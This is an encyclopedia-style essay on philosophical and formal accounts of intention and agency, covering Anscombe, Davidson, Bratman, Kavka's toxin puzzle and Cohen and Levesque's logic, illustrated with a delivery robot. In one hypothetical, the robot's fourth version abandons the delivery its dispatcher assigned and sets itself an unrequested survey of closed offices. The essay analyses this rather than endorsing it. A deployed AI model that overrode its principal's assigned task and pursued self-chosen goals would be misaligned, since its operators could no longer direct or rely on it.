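# Intention, Goal-Directed Agents and Self-Directed Agents

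## What intentions, goals and agents are

An intention is an attitude that settles what someone will do, or the purpose with which they act. A woman who intends to visit the zoo on Thursday has stopped considering whether to go, and she will probably turn down invitations that clash with the visit. Philosophers study intentions because people rely heavily on them to explain and judge what others do. A driver who aims his car at a pedestrian and a driver who skids into one may cause the same injuries, but people judge them differently. Computer scientists adopted the idea to design programs that have to choose a course of action and keep to it for a while.

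As far as anyone can tell, much behaviour that looks purposeful involves no intentions. Bacteria swim towards food, and a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low. People, by contrast, choose some of their purposes and sometimes conclude that a purpose was a mistake. Many machines fall in between, since they pursue the purposes people give them with great skill. When circumstances change, does it matter that those purposes came from someone else?

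### Agents and goals

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in ways that depend on what it senses. Many philosophers use a stricter definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* starts with fire, which is active in a thin sense when it burns a log. Ants that build a nest and a cat that stalks a bird act in a fuller sense, and a tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle sets apart what human beings do intentionally, such as making a phone call or knitting a sweater. According to the encyclopedia's entry *Agency*, philosophers have usually kept the word "agency" for intentional action, and the standard conception of an agent is a being that can act intentionally.

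Adopting the strict usage would prejudge too much, because it excludes bacteria and perhaps every robot before anyone has looked at what they do. Barandiaran and colleagues take an intermediate position in a 2009 proposal reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They credit bacteria with "minimal agency" because a bacterium regulates its exchanges with its environment and keeps itself alive through its metabolism, but they deny it to artificial systems, which have no metabolism to maintain. The generous definition includes both bacteria and artificial systems and leaves their differences to be described.

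*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a working paper updated in July 2026, profiles agents on seven dimensions: representing the environment, having goals, attaching expected values to possible behaviours, deciding, planning and self-monitoring, learning from feedback, and doing all this with more or less independence from outside control. A sponge larva scores low. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, yet it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a coral reef to anchor itself. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks the floor for dust also scores low. Both still differ from a grain of sand carried by a current, even if the sand happens to follow the same path.

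The sand lacks a goal, which is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour tends to bring about or maintain. The American psychologist William James (1918) gave the classic illustration in *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook first published in 1890. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if someone covers the magnet with a card, they press against the card for ever and never move round its edge. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly, but if somebody builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds a way round. The filings' path is fixed, and whether they reach the magnet "depends on accidents", whereas Romeo keeps the same end and changes his path as often as he needs to. Behaviour like Romeo's is goal-directed, meaning that it adjusts to reach a goal despite obstacles or different starting points.

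James took the choice of means to an end as the mark of a mind. But under the definition just given, a system can have a goal without picturing it, wanting it or having any thoughts at all.

### Desires, plans and intentions

Desire and intention are psychological terms. Desiring an outcome means favouring it, but not necessarily having settled on pursuing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone wants clean teeth and knows that this requires a trip to the dentist, but doesn't go because they lack the intention to. People can have many conflicting desires without making a mistake, but it is a mistake to intend to be at the dentist's and at the zoo at the same time.

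Intentions usually come with plans. A plan is a structured set of steps towards a goal, and it is nearly always incomplete. A dental patient, for example, may book an appointment for Tuesday at ten and leave the choice of bus until that morning. Commitment means holding to the intention in the meantime without repeatedly asking whether the appointment is worth the trouble, and reconsideration means reopening that question. Philosophers disagree about whether an intention is a special desire, a kind of belief, a state of its own, or an action already under way, but they mostly start from the same observations about how people use the word.

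In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished three ways people talk about intention: they speak of intending to do something later, they ask with what intention someone did something, and they call some actions intentional.

An intention to do something later is easy to mistake for a prediction because the same words can express both. "I am going to fail in this exam" is usually an estimate of the speaker's chances. But Melamed (2020), discussing this example of Anscombe's in *Anscombe and the Unity of Intention*, points out that a student who plans to hand in a blank sheet could use the same sentence to announce an intention. Someone can also intend to do something before taking any step towards it, as when they intend to review a book they haven't opened yet. The American philosopher Donald Davidson called this "pure intending".

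We can learn the intention with which someone acts by asking why they are doing it. A traveller asked why he is going to Arezzo might answer, "For the Piero della Francesca frescoes." Melamed shows how the question and answer combine into a single statement, that the traveller is going to Arezzo to see the frescoes, and this statement gives the intention with which he travels.

Anscombe used the same question to define intentional action. An action is intentional if "Why?" applies to it, where "Why?" is a request for the person's reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person replies "I did not know I was doing that". The same action can therefore be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. For example, a man who flips a switch to light a room may also alert a burglar. He flipped the switch and lit the room intentionally, but did not alert the burglar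 intentionally because he did not know the burglar was there.

In Anscombe's most famous case, a man moves his arm up and down, and in doing so he works a pump, fills the water supply of a house and poisons the people who live there. He moves his arm in order to pump, pumps in order to fill the supply, and fills the supply in order to poison the household, so each description of what he does gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes. In a variant, the man knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. For Anscombe, this answer falls outside the range that marks an action as intentional, so he does not poison the household intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) judges a version of the case differently, holding that a pumper who carries on after learning of the poison does poison the household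 intentionally, although he never intended their deaths.

So the three uses do not always occur together. A person can intend to do something without acting, as with the unopened book. A person can also act intentionally with no further intention, as when someone doodles and, asked why, says "for no particular reason". Anscombe nevertheless thought it implausible that the word was simply ambiguous. She concluded that if people are tempted to speak of different senses of a word that has only one, they do not yet understand the concept. Most later work on intention tries to explain how the three uses fit together.

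Intention is easily confused with intentionality, which in philosophy is the power of mental states to be about something. The term goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and suggests a mind directed at objects as a bow aims arrows at targets. Beliefs, hopes and hatreds all have intentionality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* explains, and intentions are just one more kind of state that has it. A belief that the third-floor office is open is about that office, but someone can hold it without intending to do anything. Likewise, if the map in a robot's memory really does represent a building, that would be an example of intentionality, but it would not settle whether the robot intends to go anywhere.

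### The delivery robot

Suppose a dispatcher loads a parcel into a wheeled robot and instructs it to deliver the parcel to an office on the third floor. The firm there has moved out, locked the door and left a notice on it, but nobody told the dispatcher. What the robot does next depends on its design.

Version one follows a fixed list of movements stored in its memory: forty metres ahead, into the lift, out at the third floor, then right. If a cleaner leaves a trolley in the corridor, it stops in front of the trolley and stays there. If the corridor is clear, it gets as far as the locked door and stays there. Its obstacle sensor means it barely counts as an agent, but like James's iron filings, it doesn't look for a way around what blocks it. It delivers the parcel as long as the building is the same as when the programmer measured it.

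Version two has a map and a destination, so when the trolley blocks one corridor, it finds another route to the door. This is Romeo's pattern, and on an ordinary day version two would be an excellent delivery robot. But the same persistence becomes absurd when the office is closed. Nobody has taken the parcel, so the goal remains unmet and version two looks for another way in. It tries the side entrance, returns to the front, and keeps trying until its battery runs down.

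Version three plans to ride up, find the office, hand over the parcel and come back. It keeps to this plan without working everything out afresh at each corner, which is a simple sort of commitment, but certain events make it reconsider. When the notice on the door shows that no handover is possible, it gives up the plan, reports the failure to the dispatcher and returns to its dock. Version three is also the earliest version with anything like an intention for the future. Version one stores its movements in advance too, but it can never reconsider whether to carry them out. Whether version three has a real intention depends on what intentions are.

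Version four checks whether the delivery still serves a purpose. Suppose the parcel contains new door signs for the firm that has left. If a caretaker unlocked the door, version three would deliver the signs because the plan could now succeed, even though leaving them in an empty office would do nobody any good. Version four drops the delivery. Then, without being asked, it sets itself the goal of finding out which other offices in the building have closed, so that nobody sends parcels to them.

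### How flexibly, and whose goal

Two things change across the four versions, so a single scale from stupid to clever doesn't capture the differences between them. From version one to version three, the robot becomes more flexible, meaning that it copes sensibly with a wider range of circumstances, but its goal still comes from the dispatcher. There is reason to ask whose goal the robot is pursuing only in version four.

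In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguished executive autonomy, the freedom to choose the means to a goal, from motivational autonomy, the freedom to choose the goals themselves. A robot has executive autonomy if a dispatcher sends it to an office and it chooses which corridor to take. According to Chai and Railton, the AI agents of 2026 mostly have this kind of autonomy. A passenger chooses a driverless car's destination and an engineer sets a coding agent's task, but the system can choose its own sub-goals and plans.

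Neither kind of autonomy guarantees the other. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found entirely new moves, and Chai and Railton report that its play improved as its developers removed human input. It was remarkably flexible in how it tried to win, but it did not choose winning as its goal and could not exchange that goal for another. Conversely, a man might decide, after long thought and without pressure from anyone, to walk to work for his health, and then take the canal path every morning, even when the canal floods. The goal is his own if any goal is, but he pursues it as inflexibly as version one.

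It is unclear whether version four is a self-directed agent, meaning one guided by its own evaluation of its actions and perhaps of its goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. If the designers built version four to save the tenants trouble, then delivering parcels was an instrumental goal from the start, and so is the survey of closed offices. In that case, version four has changed its instrumental goal much as version two changes its route at the blocked corridor, and both still serve an end that somebody else chose. If the designers built in no such end, we can still ask where the robot got the standard by which it judged the delivery pointless. A similar question arises for people, whose standards come partly from upbringing and natural selection. Philosophers have proposed various tests for what makes a goal an agent's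 own, including Harry Frankfurt's idea that persons reflect on their motives and want to be moved by some of them. Until we adopt such a test, we can say only that version four is a candidate for a self-directed agent.

The distinction matters because of the claim that agents driven by given goals are brittle and self-directed agents are not. A brittle agent does well in the conditions its designers expected and fails badly outside them. The reasoning is that whoever sets a goal in advance cannot foresee everything, so an agent that can only pursue that goal will keep pursuing it after it has become pointless, as version two does outside the locked door. An agent that judges its own goals has at least a chance of noticing that the goal is no longer worth pursuing.

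Chai and Railton say something close to this when they contrast today's AI systems with natural agents, which form and modify even their end goals. They argue that the more "wired-in" an agent's responses are, the less flexibly it adapts its perception, actions and goals to changing circumstances, although wired-in behaviour takes few resources and works well when the same circumstances recur. But an agent can have a given goal without having wired-in responses, as version two does when it chooses its route afresh each time. Their observation therefore supports the claim only if given goals tend to come with rigid behaviour, and that needs evidence.

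Whether an agent has failed also depends on whose standard is used. By the dispatcher's standard, version four has abandoned a delivery to do something nobody requested, and if it was wrong about the parcel (suppose the landlord was waiting for those signs), it has done worse than version three. It is still doing well by its own new standard. An agent that is allowed to change its goals can always look successful by choosing goals it can reach. A fair test of the claim therefore has to define success before the conditions change, and it has to compare agents that differ in whose goals they pursue but not in how many routes they can find.

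## What an intention is: desire, plan, belief or action in progress

Philosophers disagree about what an intention is even in humans, so we will try their accounts on people before asking whether the third delivery robot has one.

### Desires, beliefs and causes

Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) opens with a 1963 paper that explains acting with an intention through desires and beliefs. Someone who acts for a reason favours actions of a certain kind and believes that their action is of that kind. A cook adds sage to a stew because she wants to improve the taste and believes sage will do it. Davidson called such a pair a "primary reason". He claimed that we explain an action by finding its primary reason, and that this reason also causes the action.

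The second claim was the controversial one, because many philosophers at the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, thought that a reason explains an action by making sense of it and that causes play no part. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with Larry, who wants a haircut and a cream soda and believes he can get either at Gus the Barber. He goes there for the haircut. Both desires make sense of the trip, so making sense of it isn't enough to identify the real explanation. For Davidson, the desire for a haircut explains the trip because that desire caused it.

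His opponents have looked for another way to identify the reason Larry acted on. Some ask what Larry would have done if things had been different. He would still have gone if Gus had sold no soda, but not if Gus had stopped cutting hair. This test picks out the right reason, but a defender of the causal view can ask what makes those claims about Larry true, if not the causes of his going.

Davidson's 1963 account also required only desires, beliefs and actions, with no mysterious acts of will. In 1963 Davidson thought that the phrase "the intention with which James went to church" merely redescribed James's churchgoing in terms of his reason, which was to please his mother. He thought the phrase named nothing, although it sounds like the name of something in James's mind.

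Davidson's 1963 account, which treated talk of an intention as a way of redescribing an action, could not explain intending without acting. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house before buying any wood, and perhaps without ever having thought it over. There is no action yet to redescribe, so the intention has to be a state of the person. In his 1978 essay "Intending", Davidson argued that the same state must be present in ordinary action too. When he has written only the "a" of "action", his attitude towards writing the whole word is hardly different from what it was just before he began. If so, the 1963 account left something out even for ordinary actions, where it had seemed to work.

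Davidson concluded that an intention is a kind of judgement. Wanting something sweet means judging that an action is good in so far as it is the eating of something sweet, which can be true even if the sweet is poisonous. Intending to eat it is an "all-out" judgement that eating it is desirable, given everything the person believes about the situation. Davidson rejected the idea that an intention is a promise to oneself, since people who change their minds don't owe themselves an apology. He also rejected the idea that it is simply a want, because he wanted to go to London the following week but did not intend to, as the trip would interfere with things he wanted more.

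The causal part of the theory had a different problem. Suppose a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention caused the movement he intended, but he did not shake intentionally. Davidson's example is a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him, and his grip loosens. Philosophers call these deviant causal chains. In another of Davidson's examples, which he took from Daniel Bennett, the deviation occurs outside the body. A gunman misses, but the shot panics some wild pigs, and they trample the man he meant to kill.

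The case of the pigs is easier to handle. We can require that an intentional killing go roughly according to plan, and the gunman's plan did not involve pigs. This requirement doesn't rule out the nervous man's shaking, because he planned to shake and did. Adding an intention between his desire and his movement doesn't help either, because the intention is what made him nervous.

A more promising repair, which goes back to Harry Frankfurt among others, is to require that the mental state guide the movement as it happens instead of merely setting it off. A climber who lets go on purpose will open his hands differently if the rope turns out to be sticky, and will stop if he notices a safety latch, whereas the unnerved climber's hands make no such adjustments. This seems to capture what is missing, but similar guidance separated Romeo from the iron filings, and a system could have it without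 any intentions. Davidson continued to hold that reasons are causes, but he despaired of specifying the right kind of causing and so of turning the claim into a definition. Philosophers still have no agreed solution.

### What deciding adds to judging

In the old story, Buridan's ass stands between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. People in that position just pick one. The American philosopher Michael Bratman used such choices against Davidson's later theory. If intending to eat the left bale means judging it better than the right, an ass that knows the bales are equal can't intend to eat either. Weakening the judgement to "no worse than the alternatives" lets the ass intend to eat the left bale, but it also lets the ass intend to eat the right one at the same time, even if it knows it can have only one.

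Eugene Chislenko defends Davidson by suggesting that the ass can drift until it is a little closer to one bale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* answers that drifting does not help when someone chooses between very different things, such as a career in law and one in music, where neither is better and a slight improvement to one would not break the tie.

Weakness of will is also a problem for Davidson's view that to intend an action is to judge it better outright. Suppose a smoker concludes that he ought to quit but decides to go on smoking. Davidson had to say that the smoker judges quitting better relative to all the considerations he has in mind, but judges smoking better outright. Few philosophers have believed this, because it seems possible to judge outright that one should quit and still light up.

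In both cases the decision settles something that the judgement leaves open. Bratman made this settling the centre of his own theory.

### Plans for agents who can't think for ever

*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as parts of plans, which are usually incomplete. A desire only influences what a person does, whereas an intention controls it when the time comes to act. People tend to keep their intentions without reconsidering them, and they reason from those intentions about how to carry them out.

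Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons to form intentions about the future instead of deciding everything on the spot. First, deliberation takes time and other resources, which are often scarce at the moment of action, so deciding early lets people act on deliberation that wouldn't be possible then. Second, people need to coordinate with each other and with their own later actions. An agent that could think instantly and without using resources wouldn't need to decide early for the first reason, but it might still need to for the second, because other people can't arrange to meet someone who hasn't decided whether to come.

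His example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan doesn't specify how he will get to the airport, so he has to work that out. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he also plans to see an old friend that afternoon, so he excludes the limousine without weighing its merits. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting, which he compares on speed, convenience and cost. His existing intentions determine what he needs to think about and rule out some of the options, and he chooses among the rest based on his desires.

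Intentions have to meet some requirements that desires don't. One is consistency, which means it must be possible for a person to carry out all their intentions together in a world where their beliefs are true. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) derives this requirement from the role of intentions in coordination, since plans that can't all succeed don't help to coordinate anything. Desires don't have this role, so someone can want to be at the dentist's and at the zoo at the same time but can't sensibly intend both.

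Another requirement is means-end coherence. It is irrational to intend an end, believe that achieving it requires intending a certain means now, and not intend the means. If the traveller believes he must book his seat by Friday, by Friday he has to either intend to book it or give up the flight. He needn't choose the seat on Monday, since plans can stay incomplete until the details matter.

Intentions must also be stable. Bratman imagines arriving at a theatre and finding that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he compared the play again with the piano concert he had turned down, he might now prefer the concert. But rethinking takes time and effort and may disrupt his other plans, so it can be reasonable to buy the ticket and go in. Davidson had called an intention an "interim report" on what seems best, which does not bind a person whose view of the situation turns out to be wrong,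 but Bratman thinks this leaves out the commitment involved in intending.

Most people don't deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan. They rely on habits, which Bratman judges by how well they serve the person over the long run. A good habit will sometimes lead someone to carry on with a plan they would have dropped on reflection. Bratman accepts this, but says the person should reconsider when changing course would obviously be better even after accounting for the time and effort of rethinking.

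Any agent that can plan will sometimes persist in a plan that is no longer the best, whoever chose the goal, so planning brings some brittleness with it. How persistent the agent should be depends on how fast its surroundings change, which computer scientists have studied by experiment. Others have rewritten the theory in formal logic so that programs can follow it. Someone with firm intentions may also fail to notice new moral reasons to act differently.

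### Can a bad decision justify itself?

If deciding to do something gives a person a reason to do it, they can turn a bad choice into a good one just by deciding on it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, after the phrase "pulling oneself up by one's own bootstraps". Suppose a student has ten units of reason to revise tonight and nine to go to a party. She knows this but decides on the party anyway. If her decision adds two units of reason to go, she now has more reason to go to the party than to revise, by eleven to ten.

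Bratman uses the problem to argue that intentions are not additional reasons to weigh when deciding what to do. He thinks that treating them as reasons would also make them too weak, because other reasons could outweigh them. As long as the student intends to go to the party, she has to take the means of getting there or drop the plan.

He instead calls intentions "framework reasons". The student's intention makes the question of buses relevant and rules out staying at her desk, but it doesn't make the party any better. Keeping the intention doesn't by itself make it reasonable for her to go, either. In the 1992 paper, an intention is reasonable now if it was reasonable to form it and has been reasonable not to reconsider it since. The student's intention fails this test because it wasn't reasonable to form it.

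Critics have replied with a dilemma. Bratman argues that keeping intentions stable and coherent generally gets people more of what they want. If this benefit gives the student a reason for each act that her intentions require, then intentions generate reasons after all, and the bootstrapping problem returns. If the benefit supports only the general habit, then it may be sensible to have a habit of reasoning that leads to irrational acts, which is an odd conclusion for a theory of rationality.

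In 1987 Bratman took something like the second option, and tried to make it less odd by distinguishing the standpoint of a person reasoning within a plan from that of someone assessing the plan from outside. Later he changed the requirement itself. On the newer version, it is irrational to intend an end and believe that a means is necessary for it without intending the means. The student can avoid this irrationality by taking the bus or by giving up the party, so the requirement doesn't determine whether she has a reason to take the bus. Similarly, a person with contradictory beliefs has to change one of them, but the contradiction doesn't determine which.

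This handles bootstrapping better than stability. If dropping the end is always a way out, it is unclear what is wrong with dropping every plan as soon as it becomes tiresome. Bratman later answered that people value governing their own lives, which they can't do unless their standpoint is coherent over time. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews account of his 2018 book, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, he also regards such requirements as part of what it is to have a plan, so anyone who adopts a plan needs a special reason to abandon it. Philosophers still dispute whether any of this gives a person reason to comply when complying brings them nothing else they want.

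### Doing something intentionally without intending it

Bratman built a counterexample in three stages to what he calls the Simple View, the natural assumption that people intend whatever they do intentionally.

Suppose a skilled player tries to guide a missile into the target of a difficult video game. He doubts that he will succeed, but he hits the target through skill. He hit it intentionally, and we can also say that he intended to hit it. Now suppose the player, who is ambidextrous, plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. He hit target 1 intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so he must have intended to hit that too.

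In the final case, the machines are linked, and the player knows that he can hit either target but not both. If he is about to hit both at once, the machines shut down. Hitting either earns a reward, so he sensibly tries for each, and again he hits target 1. If the Simple View is right, he intended to hit target 1 and, by the same symmetry, target 2, although he knew he could not hit both. His intentions would then be inconsistent with his beliefs, which would make him irrational. But he has done nothing irrational, so Bratman concludes that he intended to try for each target but did not intend to hit either.

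The player steers one missile by watching target 1 and stops when he sees that he has hit it, so we can't object that he intentionally hit only "one of the two targets". That objection would work if he had fired a single gun at two targets too close together to tell apart. Hugh McCann has a better objection, which is that Bratman needs a state of aiming at target 1 that guides the player's hand but isn't an intention to hit it, so there are now two states where there seemed to be one. McCann would keep the Simple View and relax the demand for consistency when there is enough to gain. Others propose partial intentions, by analogy with partial beliefs. The games show that the Simple View, a strict demand for consistency and the claim that the player is rational can't all be right. They show which one to reject only if we already accept Bratman's account of what intentions are for.

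The man who pumps poisoned water raises the same question about side effects. Two men might pump the water knowing it is poisoned, one to kill the household and the other only for his wages. If the family starts drinking from a well instead, the murderer has the problem of finding another way to poison them, while the hired man goes on pumping. The murderer will also avoid anything that might put the family on their guard, while the hired man avoids only what interferes with the pumping. By Bratman's criteria, the murderer intends the poisoning and the hired man merely foresees it, and the difference lies in what each would do, whatever he says about himself.

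On Davidson's 1963 account, the hired man did not poison the family intentionally, since nothing about poisoning them appealed to him. Anscombe also says he did not, but according to the encyclopedia he did. Alfred Mele discusses a milder case in his encyclopedia entry *Intention* (2005). Bill vacuums his carpets even though he knows this will make Beth sneeze and counts that as a reason not to vacuum. Bratman and Gilbert Harman would say that he makes her sneeze intentionally without intending to. Mele allows that most people might agree, but he suggests that philosophers who want to explain how actions come about should use a narrower notion of intentional action that doesn't depend in this way on the agent's reasons against acting.

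Bratman defends the wider usage on the grounds that people call an action intentional partly to hold someone responsible for it, and they hold people responsible for harm they knowingly cause. He thinks responsibility can shape how we classify actions, provided that it doesn't shape our account of the agent's state of mind. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "intentional", but the difference between the two pumpers is more than verbal. The doctrine of double effect in ethics gives that difference moral weight, since it holds that a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to intend it.

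### Knowing what one is doing

People usually know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. I can know what I am writing on a board without looking at it, though I would have to look to know what somebody else is writing. Anscombe called this knowledge without observation, and thought it was essential to intentional action. It also differs from ordinary knowledge in what counts as a mistake. If a woman means to write "action" but her hand slips and she writes "auction", the mistake is in her performance and not in her judgement, because her idea of what she is doing sets the standard for what she does.

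J. David Velleman's early view was that an intention is an expectation that helps to bring about its own truth. He proposed that this works because people want to understand themselves, which includes knowing what they are doing. A man who expects to go to the shop goes because he would not understand himself if he stayed at home. Bratman objected that this account is too broad, since it implies that someone who expects to trip over a step should feel drawn to trip over it. Kieran Setiya, following Harman, restricts the account to beliefs that can guide and motivate action through practical thought. That excludes the expectation of tripping, but it leaves open why only some beliefs have this power.

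If intentions involve beliefs, Bratman's requirements are easier to explain. People shouldn't have inconsistent intentions because they shouldn't have inconsistent beliefs. Similarly, a traveller who believes that he will fly, and that flying requires booking, ought to believe that he will book. But this doesn't fully explain means-end coherence, which requires him to intend to book, not just predict that he will.

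People also seem to intend things without believing that they are doing them or will do them. Davidson imagined a man pressing hard on a page in the hope of making ten legible carbon copies. The man isn't confident that it is working, but if it is, he is making ten copies intentionally. Bratman gave the example of intending to stop at a bookshop on his way home while knowing that he goes into "automatic pilot" once he is on his bicycle, so he doesn't believe that he will stop.

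Defenders of Anscombe reply that a person can be crossing a road without ever reaching the other side. Similarly, if the man making ten copies can check the pages and make up any shortfall, he knows that he is making ten copies, even if he doesn't know whether his first attempt is producing all ten. They say that if he has only one attempt, his success is too accidental to be intentional. John Schwenkler gives a case that is harder to answer this way. A man pumps water into one of many cisterns, knowing that several are broken but not which ones. His happens to be intact. He controls the pumping completely and fills the cistern intentionally, but he can say only that he thinks he is filling it.

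Another objection is that intentions rest on reasons for acting, not on evidence that one will act. Davidson, for example, intends to shorten his mainsail because a squall is coming and it would be a shame to capsize. If deciding includes coming to believe that one will act, it begins to look like what Paul Grice called "licensed wishful thinking". Setiya answers that people who know how to do a thing may believe they are doing it, or will do it, without the prior evidence that other beliefs need. He has also weakened the link between intention and belief, suggesting that forming an intention makes a person more confident of acting than they would otherwise be. This weaker view is consistent with the case of the forgetful cyclist, but it falls far short of Anscombe's claim that he must know what he is doing.

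### Already on the way

A cook who is asked why she is breaking eggs might say "I'm making an omelette" or "I intend to make an omelette", and the two answers seem interchangeable. Most philosophers explain the first in terms of the second, but Michael Thompson argues that both refer to an action in progress. She was arguably already making the omelette when she bought the eggs, or even when she checked whether she had any. On Thompson's account, there is no point at which a mental state of intending ends and the action begins. To intend to do something is to be already on the way to doing it, even if there has been too little progress for anyone to say "she is making an omelette".

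The view that an intention is an action in progress explains why people intend to *do* things. It also explains why a decision feels like a commitment, since someone who has decided to act has in a sense already begun. But someone can plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which requires no preparation. It is also hard to say what action is in progress when a pedestrian intends not to be hit by a car.

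Mistakes are the hardest case for Thompson's theory. Suppose a man intends to walk home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turning. He can no longer take the shortest route, so if he is still in the process of taking it, he is in the process of doing something impossible. The obvious explanation of his steps is that he has a plan and is failing to carry it out, but this explanation relies on the mental state that Thompson wanted to do without.

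Levy (2021), in *Disjunctivism about Intending*, rejects both Bratman's plan-like state and the view inspired by Thompson. For Levy, someone who acts with an intention is either doing the thing intentionally or doing a failed version of it, and no common state underlies the two. The lost walker is doing the latter. We still need to know what makes his walk a failed attempt at the shortest route rather than a successful attempt at a longer one, and it is again tempting to answer by appealing to his plan.

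### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 Gregory Kavka described an offer that separates the reasons for having an intention from the reasons for carrying it out. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account when you wake up, and you can then change your mind and keep it without drinking the toxin. You are not allowed to hire a hypnotist, arrange to forget the details, or give yourself an extra incentive to drink.

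In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you will receive a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. Most people would accept a day's illness for that much money. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that. You can foresee this tonight, so you expect not to drink it, and it is hard to see how you could then intend to. Kavka concluded that intentions depend on reasons for the action itself, and that a reward for merely having an intention can't produce one.

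Mele has a slightly different explanation. He thinks most of us can't intend to drink the toxin because we are convinced that we won't drink it. He imagines Ted, who knows that an evil genius tricks him into drinking any non-lethal toxin within reach, and that he never abandons an intention without a good reason. Since Ted expects to swallow the toxin anyway, and doesn't mind whether he does so intentionally, he can decide tonight to drink it. He collects the million, which was his only reason for the decision. If Mele is right, the puzzle supports a modest version of the belief account, on which nobody can intend to do what they are convinced they will not do. In 1984 Bratman was slightly more permissive, allowing that someone might have such an intention but would normally be irrational if they did.

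Edward McClennen argued that it would be rational to drink. A "resolute chooser" forms the intention and then sticks to it, because people with that policy end up rich. David Gauthier's general view of commitment supports the same conclusion. In a passage quoted in Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (2022), Gauthier holds that it is rational to keep a commitment if one expects a better life from making and keeping it than from never having made it. Drinking meets this condition, because the drinker expects to be better off as a millionaire with a stomach ache than without the money.

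McClennen added that Bratman ought to agree, since he judges habits of reconsideration by their long-run benefits and this habit is worth a million dollars. Bratman disagrees because he exempted obvious cases from habit, and when the afternoon comes, it is obvious to the person holding the glass that drinking will bring only illness. Drinking anyway would be what J. J. C. Smart, writing about morality, called "rule-worship", which means following a useful rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better. The drawback of Bratman's position is that people who reason as he recommends, and know that they do, won't get the money.

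Bratman suspected that the answer might be different for a machine. Engineers designing a planning system choose once, based on long-run results, which strategies it will use for reconsidering its plans. Unlike a person, they don't have to justify both the strategy and the particular act to themselves, so they could reasonably build a resolute chooser. Such a machine would get the billionaire's money, but it would also keep to some plans after they had become pointless.

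### What is still in dispute

Bratman's theory describes most clearly what intentions about the future do, and is the easiest to apply to something other than a person. It is less clear that plans explain intentional action in general. People scratch, wave and doodle intentionally without having planned to, and Bratman has allowed that there may be intentional action without intention. Anyone who agrees with Anscombe that the word "intention" has a single sense will think Bratman has described one important use of it and left the others unexplained.

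Some philosophers doubt that there are any special requirements on plans. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny argue that the demands for consistency and coherence are a myth. On this view, a person who intends an end and ignores the means may well be failing to do what they have reason to do, but their incoherence is not a second mistake. Sergio Tenenbaum thinks the ordinary requirements on carrying out any extended action already explain what Bratman uses a separate state of intending to explain. It is also unsettled whether intending requires belief, and what distinguishes the right kind of causing from the kind that produces the nervous man's shaking.

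Whether the third robot has an intention therefore depends on the account. It holds a partial plan, works out the means as it goes and doesn't reconsider the delivery at every corner, which is much of what Bratman requires. On Davidson's later view it would have to judge the delivery desirable, and on Anscombe's it would have to know what it was doing and why. The robot could behave the same way in the corridor whether or not it met Davidson's or Anscombe's conditions.

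## How intention has been defined formally for artificial agents

To build a robot with intentions, or to find out whether a robot has any, we need a definition of intention that applies to programs. Computer scientists have written two main kinds. In the first, which grew out of Bratman's philosophy, an agent intends what it has committed itself to and will not readily give up. The second is based on what the agent would have done in different circumstances. An agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had the outcome been certain to happen anyway.

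### Persistent goals

In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, built intentions out of beliefs and goals. In their logic, BEL(x, p) means that agent x believes p, and GOAL(x, p) means that p is true in every future that x has chosen to aim for. They combine the two into a persistent goal:

P-GOAL(x, p) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

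The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and □ means "always", and BEFORE(q, r) means that r cannot happen until q has. So the agent believes that p is false, wants p to become true, and keeps that goal at least until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

For the delivery robot, p is "someone at the third-floor office has the parcel". When the robot sets off with the parcel on board, it has p as a goal and believes p is false. When it reads the notice on the door, it comes to believe p will never be true. It then has to give up the goal, because in this logic an agent can't aim for a future it thinks impossible.

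A persistent goal is not always an intention, because someone can persistently want it to rain without intending to do anything. Cohen and Levesque say that an agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action *after believing it was about to do it*. Requiring this belief excludes accidents. If a robot's brakes fail and it rolls down a ramp it had planned to drive down, it has not done what it intended.

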